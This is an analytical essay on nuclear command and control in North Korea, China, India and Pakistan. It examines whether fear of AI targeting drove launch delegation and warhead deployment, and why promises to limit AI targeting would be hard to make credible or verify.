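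A friendlier government in Seoul has not removed North Korea's fear. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in 2025, has ruled out unification by force and in August 2026 called for talks on a peace regime (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). But in September 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry warned that closer American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*).

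Two operations early in 2026 showed that attacks on leaders could succeed. On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. On 28 February, an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a joint US-Israeli campaign. Bulin reports that about 40 senior military officials also died. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News International that Iran was "the wake-up call" and that North Korea's leaders must now be terrified.

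Iran also offered Kim some encouragement. Its government kept functioning after losing its leader, and delegation is useful only if that happens.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the operation against Maduro. It later reported that the command running the American attack on Iran used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets. These reports do not establish that AI located Maduro or Khamenei, or that either operation would have failed without it. An Israeli strike killed Khamenei, so American use of Claude is also poor evidence about how the attackers found him.

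### Did the command system itself change?

The Institute for the Study of War makes the best case that North Korea has pre-delegated launch authority. If only Kim can order a launch, a single strike on him could prevent any retaliation. His orders may also fail to reach crews as North Korea spreads its weapons across more types of launcher and hides them in remote areas. Both problems give Kim a reason to let others order a launch.

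Both problems also grow with the arsenal. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates the arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons, with enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. He also describes realistic exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. He takes them as a sign of skill at authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime.

These exercises show that crews can practise receiving a launch order, but not that anyone except Kim can send a valid one. The institute acknowledges that Kim's willingness to delegate in practice is unclear, and the rest of the constitution gives reasons to doubt that he would. The assembly has lost its power to recall him, and he can now veto its laws and dismiss senior officials while it is not sitting. A former deputy director of South Korea's intelligence service told DW that the revision enshrines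 Kim's exclusive right to use nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Article 89 if Kim means to keep the authority himself and delegate it only in an emergency.

The texts may instead be meant mainly for foreign readers. Panda interpreted the 2022 law as a warning to Washington and Seoul that killing Kim would not spare them nuclear retaliation. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, judged that the law offered little new policy but gave more detail on command and control, apparently to make the North's war-fighting posture more believable. North Korea publicised the law at once, releasing an English version of its key clause and giving Kim's speech four pages in the party newspaper.

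Article 89 fits this interpretation less well, because North Korea withheld the new wording in March and released it more than seven months later, after Seoul had already published it. Lee Jung-chul of Seoul National University thinks the revision as a whole is meant to make North Korea look like a "normal" state, according to News First's *North Korea Grants Kim Command Over Nuclear Forces* (2026). That would also be a signal, but it has little to do with deterring an attack on Kim.

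Article 89 may also just record existing arrangements. 38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that the article does not change nuclear command and instead writes down, in broad terms, existing plans for war or a decapitation strike. The 2022 law supports this reading, because a strike that follows a plan decided in advance, when Kim may be dead or out of contact, requires another person or a machine to act. That law therefore already depended on delegation, although the word "delegate" did not appear until 2026.

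This argument's weakness is that it infers practice from a law, and governments also write laws to make an impression. Kim could have had Article 3 drafted without giving any officer a code. The law also does little to restrain him because, as Davenport observes, the legislature that passed it is largely symbolic and would be unlikely to stop him from changing course.

Most likely, the 2022 law was a warning to foreign governments, and Article 89 mostly gives a constitutional basis to what that law already implied. If command really changed, it probably did so in or before 2022, and there is no public evidence of how far the change went. Better evidence of a change would be an exercise in which someone other than Kim issued the launch order, or new protected communications between the nuclear command body and the missile bases.

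Article 89 may still matter inside North Korea. Firing a nuclear weapon without Kim's order would normally be among the worst acts of disobedience an officer could commit. If Pyongyang were under attack and Kim were silent, an officer might hesitate for fear that Kim was still alive. A constitutional clause naming a body that can lawfully order a launch would make it easier for him to obey that body, but only if he believed Kim had delegated authority to it.

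### Was AI the reason?

The evidence that AI drove these changes is weak. In 2022 Kim named the Kill Chain, which relies mainly on accurate missiles, stealth aircraft and intelligence on target locations. The law refers to attacks on the leadership and command, whatever technology the attacker uses. The Institute for the Study of War attributes Article 89 to precision strikes and the dispersal of launchers, while 38 North attributes it to plans for a decapitation strike. The institute discusses AI only as something North Korea wants for itself, citing Kim's call at a party congress in early 2026 to develop AI for national defence.

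The automatic-strike order came more than three years before the operations against Maduro and Khamenei, so neither those operations nor any AI used in them can have caused it. The operations could have prompted Article 89, which the assembly adopted 23 days after Khamenei's death, because that is enough time to insert two sentences. But according to 38 North, the revised constitution probably combines amendments from several sessions since 2021. The 2023 constitution had no such clause, so someone could have drafted Article 89 at any point between then and March 2026.

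Fear of AI may have been a motive even for the 2022 law. Officials in Pyongyang could have read the 2018 Reuters report on American efforts to find their missiles with AI. They would have had little reason to announce such a fear, because admitting it would tell the Americans that the work was worth continuing.

AI is also hard to separate from precision strikes and spying, because its main military use here is to improve both. If a missile hit a bunker that software had helped locate by sorting intercepted calls, North Korean planners might not know, or much care, that AI was involved.

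The older threats are still enough to explain everything in the texts. Given South Korean and American plans to strike him, Kim would have reason to arrange for retaliation after his death even if nobody had applied AI to targeting. AI may have strengthened a fear he already had, and it could matter more in future. Clearer evidence of its influence would be a North Korean statement naming AI targeting as a threat, or a change in how launchers move and communicate that makes sense only as a defence against automated analysis.

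## What changes when warheads are kept with their missiles?

Where a state keeps its warheads affects how quickly it can carry out a launch order and what an attacker has to destroy first. China, India and Pakistan have traditionally stored their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. China and India may now be putting a few warheads on missiles, and a senior Pakistani adviser has hinted that Pakistan may change its own arrangements in response.

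### From the bunker to the submarine

The table compares five levels of readiness. Small nuclear powers do not publish their launch times, so the times shown are rough estimates based on the work needed to launch. They assume solid-fuel missiles and trained crews.

| Level | Time to launch | Who holds the warhead | What an attacker must destroy | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
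| Central storage | Many hours to days | Guards and technicians outside the missile units | A few storage sites, or the convoys leaving them | Bunkers, fences and, in a crisis, convoys |
| Co-location at a missile base | One to several hours | The base commander, or a separate guard unit on the base | The base | A guarded bunker near the launchers' garages |
| Mating on a mobile launcher | Minutes to half an hour | The launch crew | The base, or each launcher once it has left | The launcher, but not whether it is armed |
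| Mating in a sealed canister | Minutes | The launch crew | The base, or each launcher once it has left | The canister, but not what is in it |
| Submarine patrol | Minutes after the order arrives, which may take much longer | The captain and crew | The submarine | The submarine leaving port, but not its patrol |

A warhead in central storage may need components installed before a crew can load it. Guards, technicians, drivers and launch crews therefore all have to cooperate before a launch, and a single disobedient unit cannot fire the missile on its own. The time these steps take also gives a leader a chance to reconsider.

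Satellite images can often reveal a storage site, but not how many warheads are inside. Kristensen and Korda describe a depot near Asipovichy in Belarus, the most likely site for any Russian nuclear weapons in that country. By the end of 2025 it had major new roads, a rail transfer site, high-security garages, several layers of fencing, radiation monitors and air defence positions, all typical of nuclear storage. Belarus's president claims to have dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, but as of January 2026 no public image had proved that any warheads had arrived.

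Co-location does not have to change who holds the warheads. The United States keeps an estimated 100–120 nuclear bombs at six or seven airbases in Europe, some of them for allied aircraft to carry, but American forces retain custody. The young sentry at the German airfield was part of an early and much weaker version of this arrangement.

A sealed canister makes it practical to keep a warhead permanently mated to its missile, but it does not prove that a state does so, since a state can also seal an unarmed missile in one. A submarine patrol is stronger evidence that warheads are kept with their missiles. The crew cannot return to port for warheads after an attack, so the patrol can deter only if the warheads are on board before the submarine leaves.

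Weapons counted as "deployed" are not always loaded. Kristensen and Korda's count of deployed American weapons includes about 300 in storage at bomber bases, which are co-located with their aircraft but not loaded on them.

### What separate storage protects and what it exposes

Suppose a state has 60 warheads and 60 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying any one target. If the state keeps all its warheads in three storage sites, the attacker has about an 86% chance of destroying them all. If it spreads them over twelve missile bases, the chance falls to 54%. If it puts one warhead on each launcher and scatters the launchers, the chance is 4.6%.

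Most of that improvement comes from scattering the launchers. If 60 armed launchers are parked at 12 bases, an attacker has only 12 targets to hit. But scattering the launchers doesn't help if their warheads are stored elsewhere, because an attacker can disarm all 60 by destroying the three storage sites, without finding a single launcher. A state that worries about AI searching for its launchers may therefore have a more urgent problem at its storage sites, which an attacker can find without AI.

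These figures assume that the attack comes before the state has moved anything. With a few days' warning, it could send the warheads to the launchers, and an attack on the storage sites would then hit empty bunkers. But the warheads would be vulnerable on the road. A convoy travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would take five hours, plus loading time, to reach a missile base 200 kilometres away. An attacker watching the storage site would know the convoy's starting point and could often guess its destination, so the attacker's software would have far fewer roads to search than for a launcher that could be anywhere. The defender can send out empty convoys as decoys, but a crisis may leave little time to organise them.

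Co-location shortens the warheads' dangerous journey to their missiles to a drive across the base, but it also means one strike on the base can destroy both the launchers and their warheads. If warheads are stored separately, those that survive can go to any spare launcher or aircraft. How much this matters depends on whether launchers or warheads are scarce. Kristensen and Korda list about 867 launchers and bombers for China's 620 warheads, and North Korea has more than 100 launchers for one type of medium-range missile but only about 60 warheads in all. For both countries, losing launchers would matter less than losing warheads. Pakistan has 162 launchers and aircraft for 170 warheads, so it has little to spare of either.

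Separate storage also makes conventional war less dangerous. When India struck Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025, a missile that hit a launcher's garage would probably not have hit a warhead, because Pakistan stores its warheads elsewhere. Russia is more exposed because it keeps about 200 nuclear weapons at its bomber bases, and Ukrainian drones damaged several of its strategic bombers in 2025.

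### Sharing a base with conventional forces

Military writers also use "co-located" for conventional and nuclear forces that share a base. This is a separate problem, usually called entanglement, and a state can have either without the other.

China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has 300 DF-26 launchers and has given about a third of them a nuclear role. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack DF-26s to protect their ships and destroy nuclear launchers by mistake, even if every nuclear warhead was in a bunker far away. By contrast, an American Minuteman missile in its silo always has its warhead attached, but the missile has no conventional version, so nobody could attack it believing that it was conventional.

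The two problems also have different remedies. If China moved its warheads further from its DF-26s, an attacker still could not tell which launchers were nuclear. Giving the nuclear launchers their own base would make them easier to avoid but no slower to fire. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all have missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, so any of them that adopts co-location could face both problems. A conventional raid on a shared base might then destroy nuclear warheads that the attacker did not know were there.

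### How many Chinese warheads are on missiles?

For decades, China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and had set procedures for bringing them together in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda believe that the vast majority of its warheads are still in central and regional storage. They estimate, with "considerable uncertainty", that up to 34 were with operational forces in January 2026, compared with 24 a year earlier. Thirty-four warheads would be about 5% of China's arsenal, whereas the United States deploys nearly half of its usable warheads.

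The Pentagon's recent annual reports indicate that China may be mounting warheads on the missiles of a few mobile battalions during peacetime exercises. For at least five years China's Rocket Force has also held drills that the Pentagon calls "combat readiness duty" and "high alert duty". Some of its units practise firing before an enemy's missiles can hit their positions. These drills are good evidence that China wants to launch faster, but weaker evidence that it mounts real warheads in peacetime, since a crew can practise with a dummy warhead that satellite images could not distinguish from a real one.

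China's new silos are easy to misread because a missile in a silo may not have a warhead. No public evidence shows that any of the 100 or more missiles in them carries one, although Kristensen and Korda think a few might during drills. They estimate that about 150 warheads are meant for China's silo-based DF-31B missiles, but most of these warheads are probably in storage. If China armed 100 silos with one warhead each, its total of deployed warheads would rise from 34 to about 134, and outsiders might not notice.

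China has six SSBNs, each able to carry 12 missiles, and the Pentagon reports that they conduct "near-continuous" patrols. Unnamed American officials told Kristensen and Korda privately in 2025 that the submarine on patrol may carry nuclear warheads, but outsiders cannot check this. With one warhead per missile, a full load would account for 12 of the 34 warheads and leave about 22 for missiles on land. If the submarines patrol without warheads, the total would be about 22.

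Kristensen and Korda think the apparent purpose of mating warheads with missiles is to strengthen China's ability to retaliate once its early-warning system is ready. In November 2025, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Mating does not break that promise, but it removes a physical sign that China was keeping it.

### India's twelve warheads

The 2026 SIPRI yearbook was the first to list any Indian warheads as deployed. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with "considerable uncertainty", that India may have started occasionally sending about 12 warheads to sea on one submarine. That number matches the capacity of INS Arihant, India's first SSBN, whose four launch tubes hold up to 12 short-range K-15 missiles. Abdul Moiz Khan notes in *CISS Strat View 2026* that the assessment relies on India's use of canisters and its submarine patrols. Nobody outside India has publicly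 shown that a warhead was on board, and the Indian government has neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Daily Pakistan's *Has India deployed Nuclear Warheads on Submarines amid hostilities with Pakistan?* (2026).

Some later accounts stated SIPRI's estimate with more certainty than SIPRI had. The Wire, an Indian news site, kept SIPRI's wording that India "may now occasionally deploy" warheads on missiles. By July, an analyst writing in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, said that SIPRI had found 12 warheads "operationally deployed". *Pakistan lacks response to India’s nuclear capability*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quoted an article that described a submarine on continuous patrol with warheads already mated to its missiles. A social media post that Daily Pakistan reproduced gave the figure as about 12 submarines instead of 12 warheads, although India has only three submarines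 in service.

India probably cannot yet keep an SSBN on patrol at all times. Britain has four to keep one at sea, and maintenance delays have lengthened its patrols from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days recently. India commissioned its third boat only in April 2026 and expects a fourth in 2027. Kristensen and Korda report that India has test-fired the K-15 only from the Arihant. The other boats are to carry the K-4, which still needs more tests. If only the Arihant has a working nuclear missile, India has none at sea when that boat is in port.

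The K-15 has a range of about 700 kilometres. From the Arabian Sea it could reach Karachi but not Islamabad, which is more than 1,000 kilometres inland. From the Bay of Bengal it could not reach any large Chinese city. The K-4 has a range of 3,500 kilometres, enough to reach much of China from the northern bay. The third boat, INS Aridhaman, has eight tubes for K-4s, twice as many as either of the first two. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) says such advances will improve India's ability to retaliate against both China and Pakistan.

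Indian strategists defend the submarines as a way to retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Murky Waters* (2015) called them the next logical step in India's search for an assured ability to retaliate, and warned that they would greatly affect its command arrangements. The argument is strong for a country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first, because it has to absorb the first strike. A few storage sites on land are a poor place to keep everything it would need to retaliate. If an enemy cannot find the submarines, leaders also do not have to fire before an attack lands.

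But that benefit depends on how well India's first boats hide. Pakistan would find them harder to trail than China or the United States would. India also takes on a risk it avoided for decades, because a captain out of contact with New Delhi now has armed missiles.

### Pakistan's reply

Pakistan's first official reaction was calm. On 11 June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said the report had not surprised the government, according to ARY News' *Pakistan not surprised by India's nuclear warhead deployment* (2026). The former ambassador Zamir Akram was harsher, calling mating "a dangerous escalatory step" in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026). In July he said that India was moving towards a pre-emptive first strike, and he rejected the idea that its submarines were meant only for China. APP's *Experts urge stronger deterrence, maritime CBMs amid India’s expanding sea-based nuclear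 capability* describes him as an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He has a point about the weapons India has at sea today, since the K-15 threatens southern Pakistan far more than it threatens China.

In October 2026 three former heads of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division spoke about the Indian deployment, including the retired generals Khalid Kidwai and Sarfraz Sattar, who appeared at a conference in Islamabad. Kidwai, who now advises the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, said that Pakistan could review its own deployment options, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand*. He did not say what might change. He argued that putting warheads on submarine missiles made India's no-first-use promise less credible. Sattar cited canisters,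 missile defences and missiles with several warheads as further reasons to doubt the promise.

Mazhar Jamil, who also advises the National Command Authority, spoke the same month at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Arab News (2026) quotes the institute's transcript, in which he said India's capability for "continuous-at-sea-deterrence" weakens its promise and "points toward India adopting an offensive first-strike posture". He also complained that India gives no advance notice when it tests submarine missiles. The complaint is reasonable whatever India intends, because a test without notice could look like an attack.

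His claim about a first strike is weaker. A state that plans to strike first chooses the moment, so it can quietly mount its warheads beforehand and has little need to keep any on patrol. Constant readiness is more useful to a state that expects to be attacked. The Arihant also adds little to India's ability to strike Pakistan. India has about 104 warheads for its land-based missiles, which can reach all of Pakistan, while the submarine's 12 cannot reach the north. Those 12 are far too few to destroy Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers, though they could do great damage if some of Pakistan's storage sites were within range.

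Sattar's list is more troubling for India's case, because missile defences and missiles with several warheads would both help a state that struck first. Pakistani doubts also predate the submarine patrols. The analyst in Dawn notes that India's defence minister publicly questioned the no-first-use policy in 2019. India has kept the policy since then, and its defences are far from guaranteeing a successful first strike, but a Pakistani planner would be unwise to treat the promise as permanent.

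In the same speech, Kidwai called India "target-rich" and said "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide", according to *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric*, an article in The Tribune by a former chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board. An Indian planner who believed him would have good reason to want more warheads at sea, on the submarines Kidwai opposes. The article defends the submarines as a second-strike force and objects that Kidwai treats them as proof of the opposite.

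Pakistan could reply in several ways. Kidwai said it would have to develop its own sea-based weapons. The obvious candidate is the Babur-3, a cruise missile with a 450-kilometre range that Kristensen and Korda expect to enter service around 2027. Pakistan has no nuclear-powered submarine, so the missile would go on diesel-electric boats, which have to come near the surface regularly to recharge their batteries and are easier to find when they do. Pakistan would then have mated warheads at sea without the main benefit of putting them there, which is that they are hard to find.

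The Dawn analyst goes further, suggesting that if India keeps up the pressure, Pakistan may see no choice but to deploy warheads across all of its forces. This is one writer's opinion, not a policy. In *Stability under Pressure*, Rabia Akhtar (2026), a Pakistani scholar of nuclear strategy, argues instead that the country needs "doctrinal discipline" and not louder nuclear signals.

### Pakistan's storage and the Nasr problem

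Kristensen and Korda say that Pakistan stores all of its roughly 170 warheads separately from their launchers. Outsiders know little about the details, including how long it would take to mount the warheads. Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) describes its policy as deliberately ambiguous, though Kidwai appeared to reject such a promise outright in May 2024.

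Separate storage is poorly suited to Pakistan's Nasr, a short-range missile developed to stop a fast Indian armoured advance, which Indian planners discussed under the name Cold Start. Its warheads are stored elsewhere in peacetime, but the missile has to be close to the fighting to be useful. Kristensen and Korda count 24 launchers and give the missile a range of 70 kilometres. A launcher 30 kilometres behind the front could therefore hit targets no more than 40 kilometres beyond it.

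If Indian tanks crossed the border, Pakistan would have to bring up to 24 warheads to the front along roads that Indian aircraft and drones were probably watching. It could move them before it was sure that it faced an invasion, or wait and risk some convoys not getting through. It could also store the warheads near the border beforehand, where Indian forces might overrun them. Once the warheads reached the launchers, the launcher commanders would have armed weapons and an enemy approaching. The Carnegie Endowment's *India’s Nuclear Options and Escalation Dominance* (2016) concluded that such weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use, and that Pakistani commanders would face more pressure to use or lose them if India acquired similar ones.

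Kidwai, by contrast, has called these missiles "weapons of peace", according to Dawn's *Pak N-capabilities ensure sovereignty against external threats*. He argues that they deter India from starting even a limited war. The fighting of May 2025 counts against this, because India attacked Pakistani bases anyway. It is consistent with the weaker claim that the missiles deter a ground invasion, since India sent no armoured columns across the border, although it may have had other reasons not to.

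Pakistan has since created an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. According to Dawn, Kidwai says the command will raise the nuclear threshold by giving Pakistan another option before nuclear use. If it does, Pakistan would have less need to rush Nasr warheads to the front. But India would then have to judge whether an incoming Pakistani missile belonged to the conventional force or the nuclear one.

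Pakistan is meanwhile centralising its command. According to The Tribune, it amended its National Command Authority law in 2026 to create a Commander of the National Strategic Command, who will advise Field Marshal Asim Munir, the head of the armed forces. Centralised command suits a state that wants to keep its warheads in storage until its top leaders order them out. It would be harder to reconcile with armed launchers spread along a border or a submarine out of radio contact.

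### Did AI drive these moves?

None of the governments involved has named AI as a reason for putting warheads on missiles. Kristensen and Korda list several causes of nuclear modernisation in general, including ageing weapons, lobbying and the lack of arms control treaties. They think the most important cause may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as rivals improve their offensive and defensive weapons. AI could be one of those improvements, but they do not single it out.

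Fear of AI also can't have been the original cause, because the Chinese and Indian programmes were both well under way before anyone had much reason to fear AI. China set a goal of putting nuclear weapons at sea in the early 1980s. India began its nuclear submarine programme in the 1970s and launched the Arihant in 2009, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The submarine may first have carried warheads on patrol about 16 years later.

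South Asian officials discuss AI in other contexts. The Nation's *Pakistan calls for int'l steps to curb emerging security threats* reports a speech on disarmament in which Pakistan's foreign secretary listed AI among the technologies reshaping battlefields. The Dawn analyst comes closest to making the connection. He writes that AI-enabled command systems are already speeding up crises in South Asia, and that Indian warheads at sea further shorten the time for a response. He says AI makes the deployment more dangerous but does not say AI caused it. At the October conference, Sattar's examples of new military technology from the 2025 fighting were drones, BrahMos missiles, cyber operations and electronic warfare.

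General N. S. Raja Subramani, India's chief of defence staff, said surveillance is now so persistent that "anybody who is seen will be fixed and killed". Republic World's *CDS Gen NS Raja Subramani Outlines 10 Trends Shaping Future Warfare* reports that he also named AI as a priority. He was talking about war in general, but his reasoning applies at least as well to missile launchers as to tanks. A state that feared this for its launchers would have a reason to hide its weapons at sea.

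AI could also affect South Asia indirectly. In *Nuclear Tetraplex*, a Belfer Center seminar, Akhtar traced a chain reaction from rivalry between the United States and China through India to Pakistan. If American AI made China more worried about its launchers, China might put more warheads on missiles, India might respond to China, and Pakistan to India. Pakistan could then end up with armed launchers because of American software that was never directed at it, though its officials would truthfully give India as the reason.

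## Why might assurances about AI targeting not be believed?

The United States could try to calm such fears by promising not to use AI to find or attack a rival's nuclear forces. No nuclear-armed state is known to have made this specific promise. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to pre-delegate launch authority or to arm its missiles in peacetime.

The promise would be hard to word. If it ruled out using AI to find nuclear forces, American analysts would have to give up software that sorts satellite pictures of North Korean missile bases, even in peacetime. If it ruled out only attacks, it would be easier to make, but the United States would keep an up-to-date list of targets and could change its mind in minutes. Either version would also have to cover commanders and communications.

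### Promises about human control

The promises governments have already made about AI and nuclear weapons concern their own decisions to launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution also covers AI in states' own nuclear command systems.

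A president could keep all these promises and still order a disarming strike on launchers that AI had found. McGuire says people often misread the American pledge as "no AI in NC3". He calls that profoundly wrong, because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection. Su and colleagues list targeting among the main uses of AI in nuclear command systems. They find that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions humans must control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the broad principle of human control needs practical safeguards to support it.

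Making the pledge also meant giving up little. McGuire recalls that when he suggested it in 2021, Pentagon officials could not see why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks it got into the review partly because they had bigger problems. China's acceptance is more informative, since Beijing rarely agrees to anything about nuclear policy. But Vaddi would not call the 2024 statement an agreement, as the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that it was a valuable first step but that much work remained.

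### How far should a promise change a rival's mind?

Suppose North Korean officials think there is a 50% chance that the United States is hostile, meaning it would launch a disarming strike if it expected the strike to succeed. Imagine 100 hostile governments and 100 peaceful ones. All the peaceful ones would promise not to use AI against North Korea's arsenal. So would 90 of the hostile ones, because lying would do them little harm and might persuade the target to relax. Of the 190 governments that promise, 90 are hostile, so an American promise should lower the officials' estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile only from 50% to 47%.

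Now suppose the United States accepts a limit that would take away its ability to strike, so only 20 of the hostile governments would accept it. Since 20 of the 120 governments that would accept the limit are hostile, the officials should lower their estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile to 17%.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the promiser is hostile, given its signal, equal the odds before the signal multiplied by the share of hostile states that would send it and divided by the share of peaceful states that would. The table applies the rule to four signals, using invented shares, and adds a more suspicious rival that starts out 80% sure the promiser is hostile.

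| Signal | Hostile states that would send it | Peaceful states that would send it | Belief in hostility, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verbal promise | 90% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| A limit that is hard to evade | 20% | 100% | 17% | 44% |
| The same limit, if evading it is easy | 80% | 100% | 44% | 76% |
| A limit that also hurts peaceful states | 20% | 60% | 25% | 57% |

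The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of costly reassurance on this logic. A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by making a concession that a hostile state would be unwilling to make. Kydd applied the theory to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders had talked about peace for decades without persuading the West. Giving up troops and missiles was more convincing because a government planning to attack would have wanted to keep them.

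*Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) distinguishes sunk costs, which a state bears immediately, for example by cancelling a military exercise, from tying hands, where a state accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, for example when its leader makes a public promise. Tying hands works poorly for assurances about AI targeting because the leader is penalized only if someone discovers the breach. A rival might not discover that American software had been tracking its launchers until the attack, and embarrassment would be unlikely to restrain a government that had decided to start a nuclear war.

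A limit on AI targeting would need to resemble the second row of the table, but in practice it would probably be closer to the third or fourth.

### Tools that also serve conventional war

An article in War on the Rocks uses two tests from research on arms control to explain why some technologies are hard to limit. The first is whether outsiders can distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into other activities, because inspecting a widely used tool exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Biotechnology does badly on both tests because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets.

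AI for finding missile launchers does badly on both tests too. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to find China's conventional DF-26 missiles before they fired at its ships, but the same software would also find the nuclear ones. The United States could not keep a promise to search only for conventional DF-26s, even if it made the promise sincerely. Promising not to search for any DF-26s would leave American sailors exposed, so a peaceful American government might well refuse.

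In Korea, the same satellites and software could search for both nuclear missiles and the artillery that threatens Seoul. The Pentagon already uses AI for ordinary military work, and Scharre and Depp say that its priorities are planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office tasks, with nuclear uses clearly less urgent. That ranking would do little to reassure North Korea, because finding launchers is a task for intelligence analysis.

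The United States and the Soviet Union met this problem in talks about anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count its space shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to offer a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. The talks failed, though around the same time the two governments signed an agreement limiting long-range missiles, which are hard to mistake for anything else.

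### Software that nobody can count

A government can show that it has given up a missile silo by blowing it up in view of its rival's satellites. It cannot show in the same way that it has deleted a program that recognises missile launchers, because it could have kept a copy. Its engineers could also take a program that finds lorries and retrain it on pictures of launchers, perhaps in days, with no change visible by satellite. A rival therefore has to consider both what the software does now and how quickly it could be retrained.

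Officials who make the promise may not know whether their government is keeping it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States protects its most sensitive military projects in "special access programs", which only a few named people may know about. Some Pentagon officials can see all of their own department's programs but not those of the intelligence agencies, while many intelligence officials can see their agencies' programs but not the Pentagon's. The very few people who can see everything are senior and busy. An American diplomat could therefore mistakenly assure North Korea, in good faith, that no program for tracking its launchers existed.

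Admitting that the capability exists can also make it less effective. Green and Long explain that some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once the enemy knows how they work. In the 1960s the United States kept quiet about its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the advantage. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States also developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington did not hint at it because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

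Software that finds launchers would often become less useful if it were revealed, because the defender could disguise whatever feature it looked for. The United States would therefore deny having such software, or say nothing, whether or not it had any, so North Korean officials could learn almost nothing from a denial.

States sometimes reveal secret capabilities, and *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019) finds that they are more likely to do so when they could replace the capability and doubt that the rival can counter it. A review of that article, *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), adds that a state can demonstrate a capability while hiding the technical details. It also notes that under extreme secrecy, crews may use a system badly because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions. These points explain why a state might reveal a tracking system to frighten a rival,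 but they give it no reason to reveal one to reassure a rival, since the disclosure would expose the system and confirm the rival's fear.

A state can also use disclosure to deceive. In the 1980s American intelligence reportedly fed the Soviets false technical information about stealth aircraft while letting them see that stealth worked. A North Korean officer who obtained a secret American document describing the failure of a tracking program would have to consider whether the Americans had planted it.

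### Why inspections would not settle the matter

Inspectors could in principle check whether a state was keeping its promise. But *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections often fail because they have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. In a simplified form, a state will keep an agreement without inspections only if

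δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

On the left, S is the value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war. The other side can offer some or all of this value as a reward for compliance. On the right, G is how much better off the state would be if it cheated successfully than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The chance that an attempt succeeds is λ, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

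If S is 10, G is 40, λ is 10% and the discount is ignored, the rival needs about a 22% chance of detecting an attempt whose cost, k, is 1. Retraining existing software costs almost nothing, unlike building a warship, and if k falls to zero the required chance rises to 33%. The model also assumes that the rival learns at once when cheating has succeeded, which is reasonable for a fleet but doubtful for a program on a secret network. Without that assumption, the required chance rises to roughly 44%. North Korea's spies would be unlikely to have anything near that chance of detecting cheating inside the American intelligence agencies, so the agreement would need inspectors.

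American officials would have strong reasons to keep those inspectors out. North Korean experts who examined the software could learn which features gave their launchers away and disguise those features. They might also learn how the United States finds artillery, submarines and people. North Korea would have a similar reason to withhold recent pictures of its launchers. Testing the program on such pictures is the obvious way to show that it cannot recognise the launchers, but engineers would want the same pictures to train it.

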